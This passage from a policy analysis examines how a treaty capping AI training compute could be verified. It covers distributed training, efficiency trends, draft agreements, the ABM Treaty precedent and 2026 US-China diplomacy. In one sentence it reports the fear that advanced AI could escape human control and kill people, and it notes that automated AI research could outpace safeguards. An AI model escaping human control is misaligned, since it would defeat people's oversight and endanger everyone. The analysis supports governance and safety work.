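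An agreement could instead define a training run by the model it produces and add up the computation at every contributing site. A ceiling in FLOP should work this way, but the text would have to be explicit, or a developer might claim that each site was conducting a separate run. Verifiers would also need to compare records from different sites. If they re-ran part of a site's declared training, an update from another site should show up as a change in the parameters that training on the site's own data would not produce. The operator would then have to say where the update came from.

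This would not work at undeclared sites, so the agreement would also need a rule about total capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from the principle that every combination of chips able to exceed the threshold must be monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that verifiers may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers.

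One way to apply the principle would be to give each country an allowance of unmonitored chips, too small to reach the ceiling even if all the chips were used together. About 63,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed would take a year to perform 10²⁷ operations. With a ceiling of 10²⁵, the allowance would be only about 630 chips, which universities and small companies could easily use up.

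A site's memory matters as well as its speed, because the site must hold a copy of the model or split it with other sites, and splitting makes training less efficient. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below a limit on computing capacity and still be useful for training a large model. Rahman suggests requiring registration for any site that exceeds a limit on either computing capacity or memory. This change would make an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP training run an estimated 50 percent more expensive.

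The ABM Treaty had a similar problem, since its rules applied to each radar separately while the Bush administration worried about what eight lawful ones could do together. But small radars threatened the treaty less than small data centers would threaten an AI agreement, because they either depended on large radars or, like Flat Twin, would have taken years to deploy nationwide. Small data centers can together do the same work as a large one, though less efficiently, from ordinary buildings hundreds of kilometers apart. A large training run still needs a large number of chips, but they no longer have to be in one place.

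## Do gains in efficiency shrink the facility that has to be watched?

Spreading a training run over many sites divides the same chips among more buildings. Gains in efficiency reduce how many chips the run needs, so a developer might eventually get the same result from one site too small to find. The ABM Treaty's limit on radar potential was a fixed number, although better computers made it less meaningful. A limit on AI would have to account for both newer chips, which do more computing per megawatt, and better training methods, which get more capability out of the same computation.

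### More computing from each megawatt

Google's data center in Omaha shows the change in chips clearly, because Epoch AI estimates that every building there has the same IT power, 79 megawatts. The buildings differ in the generation of Google's TPUs they hold. The last two rows of the table are projections, since Google had cleared the land for those buildings but had not started construction in May 2026.

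| Building | Begins operating | Computing added (H100-equivalents) | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1.98 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.65 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

Epoch AI puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts in September 2026, and at 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in 2028. The average power per H100-equivalent therefore falls from 1.19 to 0.44 kilowatts. The fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first but might look the same from above.

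A limit in megawatts would allow more computing every year without anyone renegotiating it. The search for hidden sites would also get harder. The smallest sites that satellites have reliably found have roughly 10 megawatts of IT power. A site that size would hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents with the chips in Omaha's first building and about 51,000 with those projected for the fifth.

A limit in FLOP avoids most of this problem, because a training run of a given size takes the same number of operations on any chip. The treaty would still have to define an operation, because developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to shorter formats that chips process faster. Shorter formats have increased the computing available per dollar by up to ten times, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

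More efficient chips help an evader only if the evader can get them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden site would have to use older chips, which would draw as much power as before. Halting chip production would have a similar effect.

### Less computation for the same capability

Tracking chips doesn't stop an operator from using better training methods, because they also work on old chips. Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach a given level of capability, and their estimates differ widely.

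The best-known estimate is that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, so it is compatible with much faster progress.

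Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold. They used 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then assumed the following relationship:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

In this formula, k is how much a model gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6.

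The estimate of k is the weak point because the researchers needed families of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta. Two implied gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implied twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly the computation needed to match existing models falls. For each level on an index that averages ten tests, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave about 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold,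 so the average is not very reliable. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

One direct comparison supports a high estimate of efficiency gains. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation, which is equivalent to a gain of about 40-fold a year.

Catching up is easier than going first because later developers know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their estimate, while Scher included them. Critics replied to Scher that developers may have prepared newer models better for the tests, and that many of these models reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

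The rate that applies to an evader depends on its goal. An evader trying to match an existing model might progress at something like Scher's rate. The lower estimates are probably a better guide if it is trying to surpass every existing model while an agreement holds everyone else back, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

These rates might not hold at a small site. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), replacing an older model design, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Much of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from using a few good designs in ever larger runs, and a ceiling on the size of runs would slow that progress. But the experiments went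 no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is a projection to runs 100,000 times larger.

Epoch AI's article on these estimates suggests that much of the remaining gain comes from better data. Its author guesses that overall efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### How quickly the required site shrinks

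Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, in a run of fixed length. The number needed later is:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10,000 are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
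| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Satellites can find most undisguised sites of the first size but few of the second. A verifier that relied on finding buildings would have about four years at the lowest rate, or about one at the highest, before the necessary site shrank to the second size.

Better chips would make the site harder to find even sooner. At Omaha's average power use per H100-equivalent in September 2026, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 119 megawatts. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut that to 12 megawatts, and the chips projected for the fifth building would cut it further, to 2 megawatts.

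The site would shrink this fast only if the evader knew about each improvement. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but published almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. A small private group would therefore lag behind the best methods, though a government with a leading AI company on its territory might not.

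### What the largest clusters would still reveal

Large sites benefit from efficiency too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

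Watching the largest clusters could show governments what smaller ones will be able to do later. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 148 times as many as a site with 10,000. If both trained a model for the same length of time, the small site would match Colossus 2's present capability once efficiency had improved 148-fold. This would take 4.5 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, 2.8 years at sixfold and 1.2 years at 60-fold.

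Governments could use that time to prepare. If the first model was good at finding flaws in software, for example, its developer could help fix those flaws before weaker models found them. Preparation may not always work. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities favor the attacker, and that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

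Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of computing addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". This depends on the leaders continuing to advance. Others would catch up if improving the leaders' models no longer made them more useful, or if the leaders stopped under an agreement. Pilz and colleagues expect a long pause to become harder to maintain as more developers gain the means to break it.

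Their argument therefore works well for an agreement that only requires states to announce large training runs, but it helps little with a ban on models above a fixed level of capability. Verifying such a ban means watching even the smallest site that can reach that level, no matter how much further the largest clusters could have gone.

### Capability that does not come from one large run

The link between capability and the size of a training run is also weakening. A reasoning model uses extra computing at inference to write out intermediate steps, try several approaches and check the results. On the index Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison cost far less to train than the larger one but more to run, because it wrote much longer answers.

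A model typically needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token. A model with a trillion parameters would use 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for an answer of a thousand tokens and 2 × 10¹⁸ for one of a million tokens. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed could produce more than 200,000 million-token answers a day. None of this computation would count toward a ceiling on training. A site too small to train a powerful model could still make heavy use of a stolen copy.

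So a verifier might have to watch where models go as well as where developers train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data center, then monitoring that data center closely.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it usually starts from a model that has already been pre-trained, so a developer with a suitable model need not repeat the most expensive stage. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times more training computation. Companies publish little about how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, so existing estimates of efficiency don't fully account for it.

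Some draft agreements have separate rules for training after the first stage. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limits this training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its ceiling for a full training run. A hundred H100-equivalents, which fit in a shipping container, could do that much computation in about 23 days. *A Narrow Path* requires a license for changes that make a model more capable, without setting a numerical limit. Like other rules based on capability, this one would require inspectors to test models.

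### Lowering the ceiling

A ceiling in FLOP holds capability constant only if the parties lower the ceiling as methods improve. To keep ruling out the same models, parties that began with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to lower it to 10²⁴ after 6.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, 3.9 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at 60-fold. With the ceiling that low, searching for buildings would be of little use.

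Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the ceiling falls. Monitoring chips at known sites depends much less on the ceiling, because inspectors can check each chip individually, but it costs more as the rules cover more sites. The parties could make later reductions easier by monitoring many more chips from the start than the first ceiling requires.

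They would also have to agree on the size of each reduction. A formula in the treaty could spare them a new negotiation every year, but it would need a rate of progress, and the main estimates differ by a factor of 20. If the rate were too low, more capable models would become legal, while too high a rate would ban harmless work and bring more small sites under inspection than necessary.

The ABM Treaty had trouble with a much slower technological change. It defined a missile defense as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, which promised talks about defenses based on "other physical principles", gave no test for when a new device could substitute for one of these components. In the 1980s the US Army put an infrared telescope on a Boeing 767 to track warheads. The treaty banned airborne components, so the government called the telescope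 an "adjunct", meaning it could assist a radar but not replace one.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defenses as long as they used new kinds of technology. Several of the treaty's American negotiators rejected this reading, and the dispute was unresolved at the end of the decade. Each side had promised to discuss new technology, but this was of limited use when one government wanted to exploit it.

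The new sensors were physical objects, and the other side could observe the aircraft, satellites and missile ranges used to test them. A better training method requires no new equipment, so other governments might notice it only when a model performed better than they expected from its declared computation. If the developer kept the model secret, they might not notice it at all.

### Restricting research on efficiency

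States could also try to slow the improvement in methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the size of training runs. One way to check compliance would be to monitor where researchers work. *How to Catch a GPU* found this measure in both the draft and an earlier paper on verification. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future research the question of how much a research ban would slow the fall in the computation needed.

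Such a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on training. A single H100 at half its peak speed can run a 10¹⁸ FLOP experiment, the largest size used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in about half an hour. No satellite would detect that, and a registry of chips could not distinguish it from millions of other small jobs.

But large advances may require large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the most important past advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. If this remains true, a ceiling on training would also slow research on efficiency, and a separate ban on that research would add less.

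A ban on algorithm research could also miss much of the progress. If most of the gains come from better data, the parties would have to restrict activities such as filtering text and writing practice problems for models, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial work. The same improvements also make lawful AI services cheaper, so every party would lose by giving them up.

Automated research could quickly make any of these rules obsolete. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems could improve AI software without human help. Each improvement might speed up the next without additional hardware, and once-adequate safeguards could soon fail. Epoch AI's article on efficiency argues that such rapid progress is unlikely, because automated researchers would probably still need a lot of computing for large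 training runs, but it gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A gain of that size would reduce a requirement of 100,000 H100-equivalents to one.

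## What would an agreement need besides observation, and do governments want one?

As training needs fewer chips, verifiers can learn less of what they need to know from photographs of large buildings. An agreement would have to give its parties other sources of information and a way to act on what they learn. The ABM Treaty relied on one article that protected satellites and another that created a commission for complaints. Published drafts of AI agreements would require much more, including foreign inspectors who could prevent a training run from starting. The United States and China have so far agreed on little beyond warning each other about incidents.

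### How an agreement built on data centers could work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft that Aaron Scher co-wrote, sets out a complete system. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. Scher and his co-authors describe their figures as best guesses that need more study.

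Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The list would give each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. These declarations would make satellite photographs more useful. An outside analyst often has to guess which chips a site holds, and a wrong guess can change the estimate by half. With a declaration, the analyst could check whether the site's cooling equipment fits the chips its owner reported.

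The draft repeats the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and not to deliberately hide things from them. The second promise would need more precise wording. The ABM Treaty did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and the same exception for data centers would let Amazon keep using its standard buildings, which have no conspicuous fans. The parties could instead require cooling equipment that is visible from above, or send inspectors to measure it at buildings of unusual design.

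Other rules would make it easier to tell what a site is used for. Under the draft, countries would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with computers that do other work. The draft cites START I, which barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites. But according to its notes, mixed sites are common, and separating the equipment might cause more trouble than monitoring it. The draft has no rule against military and civilian work at the same site. It would let sensitive facilities have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which would give a government with something to hide a reason to call its site sensitive.

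A stricter rule could ban military computing at any site used for large training runs. Inspectors could then enter those sites with less risk of learning military secrets, the danger that Vaynman and Volpe associate with widely used technologies. The armed forces would need their own clusters, and someone would still have to check that those clusters were not training forbidden models.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected violations, including at undeclared sites. The host government would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's request. Until then, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. A day is too short to empty a large data center but long enough to stop a training run and erase or copy the model.

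Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year. That is far more than the three or seven that the Soviet Union and the United States argued over in 1963, but not enough to search for hidden sites at random. If a satellite search produced 10,000 false leads, inspectors would need 500 years to visit them all, so they would have to start with better evidence, perhaps from an employee or a shipping record.

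The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other government still would not know what was in the building. The draft does let both governments keep using their own intelligence agencies, and it offers asylum to people who report violations.

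The same problem affects disputes. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could not rule on the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the argument lasted six years. Under the draft, an accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Those deadlines are short enough to matter even for a three-month training run. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and an accused member of the council could veto a finding against itself.

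If diplomacy failed, countries could impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centers. A country could act first and have the council review its action afterward, and the other parties would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression. Scher and his co-authors argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would accept a strike on its territory because it had promised to in a treaty. Daley suggests milder steps for the two rivals, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. These would do less to stop a training run in progress, but a government might actually use them.

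### How strict the proposed limits are

The proposals differ most in how much training they would allow. The table compares the 2025 draft with two looser plans: *A Narrow Path*, which would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Proposal | Ceiling on a training run | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors' approval above 10²² FLOP; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models |
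| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | A license for changes that make a model more capable |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Registration above 10²⁵ FLOP; 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model |

The lowest thresholds in the 2025 draft are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Working at half their peak speed in the faster 8-bit format, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the draft's ceiling. An unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments but would reach the ceiling slowly.

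The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using those models but restrict further training of them. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below current levels. That treaty required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

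For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show their training code and data to the technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques from an agreed list. These rules would be far more intrusive than anything in the ABM Treaty, because each government could stop medium-sized projects in the other's country and would learn a good deal about the ones it allowed.

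The two plans with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave room for a run twice the size of Grok 4's. But *Keep the Future Human* counts more of the work toward the ceiling. A model's total would include the training of any earlier model it was built from and the computation used to prepare its data. If it was trained on a larger model's answers, the larger model's training would count too. This would stop a developer from splitting one large project into several smaller ones under the ceiling, but the verifier would need to know the history of every model involved, including models that belong to other companies.

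Its limit on running a model corresponds to the peak speed of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has almost 15 times that capacity. It would break the limit if one AI system used the whole site but not if many separate systems shared it, and satellites could not tell the two cases apart.

A softer option is to supervise large training runs instead of banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with rigorous oversight of any development above a compute threshold.

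All these plans use computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a developer can estimate the computation in advance, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. It adds that computation tracks capability fairly well, especially if the agreement also restricts research on better methods. The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress show that the relationship would weaken quickly without that restriction.

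### Daley's argument that better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley starts from the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. The inspected government fears what else inspectors could learn, so it limits what they can see. This leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home point to this doubt and demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and increases the inspected government's fear.

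AI could intensify this cycle because it also helps to analyze what monitors collect. Repeated reports on how many chips were busy might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how dependable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite photographs and job advertisements, the same records might suggest when the next model would be ready. The inspected government also has to consider what better software could extract from the stored data years later.

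Daley also argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. During the debates over a ban on nuclear tests, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How practical this was depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. The science narrowed the range of reasonable positions but left room for disagreement. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

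An AI agreement would face the same kind of argument. Opponents could cite Rahman's simulation of a training run spread over many small sites and say that no limit is verifiable. Supporters could answer that the simulation's largest runs go far beyond anything developers have shown to work. Both sides would be right about the evidence, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

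Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. The first is to design monitoring so that it separates whether a country is complying from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government. The second is for both sides to test monitoring methods and ways of evading them before they settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

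The mechanism he describes is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong it is. It applies mainly to monitoring that needs the inspected country's cooperation. A government can't limit satellites' access except through the kind of concealment a treaty would ban. This is an advantage of watching large buildings, even though the pictures leave the most important questions unanswered.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

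Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American research organization that published the article, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They say countries compete over chip time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, none of which is well suited to inspections or caps.

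Dodge and Hochberg edited the section containing this argument, but they disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote it. The argument should be answered regardless of who drafted it.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument that nothing can be counted is strong against rules about how people use AI. But a ceiling on training applies before anyone has a model to use. Daley, who does not mention their article, defends such a ceiling for the near term because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He also thinks the ceiling will become less useful as developers find other ways to add capability. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore too quick to rule out counting, though what can be counted may matter less over time.

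Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also depends on counting equipment. They want the United States to advance as quickly as it can and to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. The United States could not deny China these things without knowing how many chips exist and where they go. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the present controls can be evaded, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations trying to use restricted American chips through cloud services. A treaty would face similar evasion, but it could at least give inspectors access to sites in China, which export controls do not.

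The article's political argument is harder to answer. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American courts and institutions would make American companies comply. They point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet record on arms control. They also think China favors limits because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down.

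The Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports those who expect cheating, since the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building it. But the United States found the radar, had time to object, and was never in danger from it. Countries verify agreements because they do not trust each other, so an expectation of cheating is a reason to ask how soon monitors would catch it, which with AI might be too late.

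The United States is also more open than China. Permits, lawsuits and news reports provide information about American data centers, and much less of this material is available in China. So without an agreement, China can learn more about American sites than the United States can about Chinese ones. If both countries accepted the same inspections and China let the inspectors do their work, the United States would probably gain more new information than China would.

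### Whether the United States and China share an interest

Verification helps countries keep an agreement they already want. In the ABM Treaty, the superpowers limited missile defenses, which were of doubtful value because each side could overwhelm the other's defenses for less than they cost to build. Large training runs, by contrast, are very valuable to the companies that conduct them, and both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength.

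Whether the two governments have a common interest depends on what they expect from being ahead in AI. Daley's bargain, in which both announce their large training runs, is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the most advanced AI would escape human control and kill people everywhere, as Scher and his co-authors fear, neither country would gain from building it first.

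A shared fear of extinction would support the strictest agreement, but governments would first need to be persuaded that the danger is real. In the 2025 draft, Scher and his co-authors write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short might seem too small to justify a dangerous race, but Dodge and Hochberg would presumably see it as a reason to go faster.

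The interest behind the ABM Treaty did not last. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. The government wanted defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty. It did not claim that Russia was secretly building a nationwide defense, and monitoring Russian radars could not reduce the threat from other countries.

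An AI agreement could end in much the same way if developers in other countries caught up, or if one party decided it needed more advanced AI to defend itself. Leaving would also be more dangerous, because a country might already have the chips it needed, whereas the United States still had to build the defenses it wanted when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. At half its peak speed, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 16 days, and 10²⁴ in less than half an hour.

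The 2025 draft therefore requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to give up its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face the draft's Protective Actions if it appeared to be working on superintelligence. But a government that leaves because it believes its vital interests are at stake is unlikely to destroy its best computers first. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to develop weapons despite sanctions.

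The paper mentions several stronger safeguards that are not in the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The parties could also keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. These measures would make withdrawal less useful, but each would give other countries power over a country's computing in a crisis. Governments that hesitate to admit inspectors would probably find this much harder to accept.

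### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence". In American documents, the term now means AI in general, not only the far more capable systems that the 2025 draft is meant to prevent.

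The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the governments would use talks in Shenzhen to discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Shared tests could eventually help with rules about what a model can do, but they would not show whether either country was training one in secret.

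Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An outside observer would struggle to check such a promise, because it concerns who approves an order rather than any piece of equipment. China's account of the meeting also included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

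In the same week, the United States took two steps to keep AI technology away from rivals. On November 15 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted, commits the signatories to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind AI supply chains. It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security. None has the stated task of checking how countries train AI. The declaration does not name China, but Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokeswoman responded by criticizing "exclusive groupings".

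The US Commerce Department also issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

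License applications could give the Commerce Department some information about where new chips go, which would help with a future inventory, though the exemption would leave gaps. The rule is meant to control who gets the chips, and reports of it mention no requirement to show what the chips compute.

Going by government descriptions and news reports, none of these arrangements provides for verifying training or sets a limit on training that anyone could verify. The chip rule may make an agreement harder to reach, since it gives Beijing another reason to see American interest in the location of chips as an attempt to hold China back. The politics have also become complicated. Singapore, for example, signed the declaration on November 15 and became subject to the licensing rule four days later.

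The 2025 draft includes a possible path to a full agreement, and diplomacy so far is near the start of it. In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. The second stage adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centers, and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits come only in the third. The Shenzhen promise resembles a small part of the first stage, and the unfinished incident channel belongs to the second. The governments have not announced any exchange of information about data centers or training runs.

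Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump may have less freedom to make commitments than earlier in the year, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan said that Trump's ability to deliver on his promises had declined. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore support from both parties.
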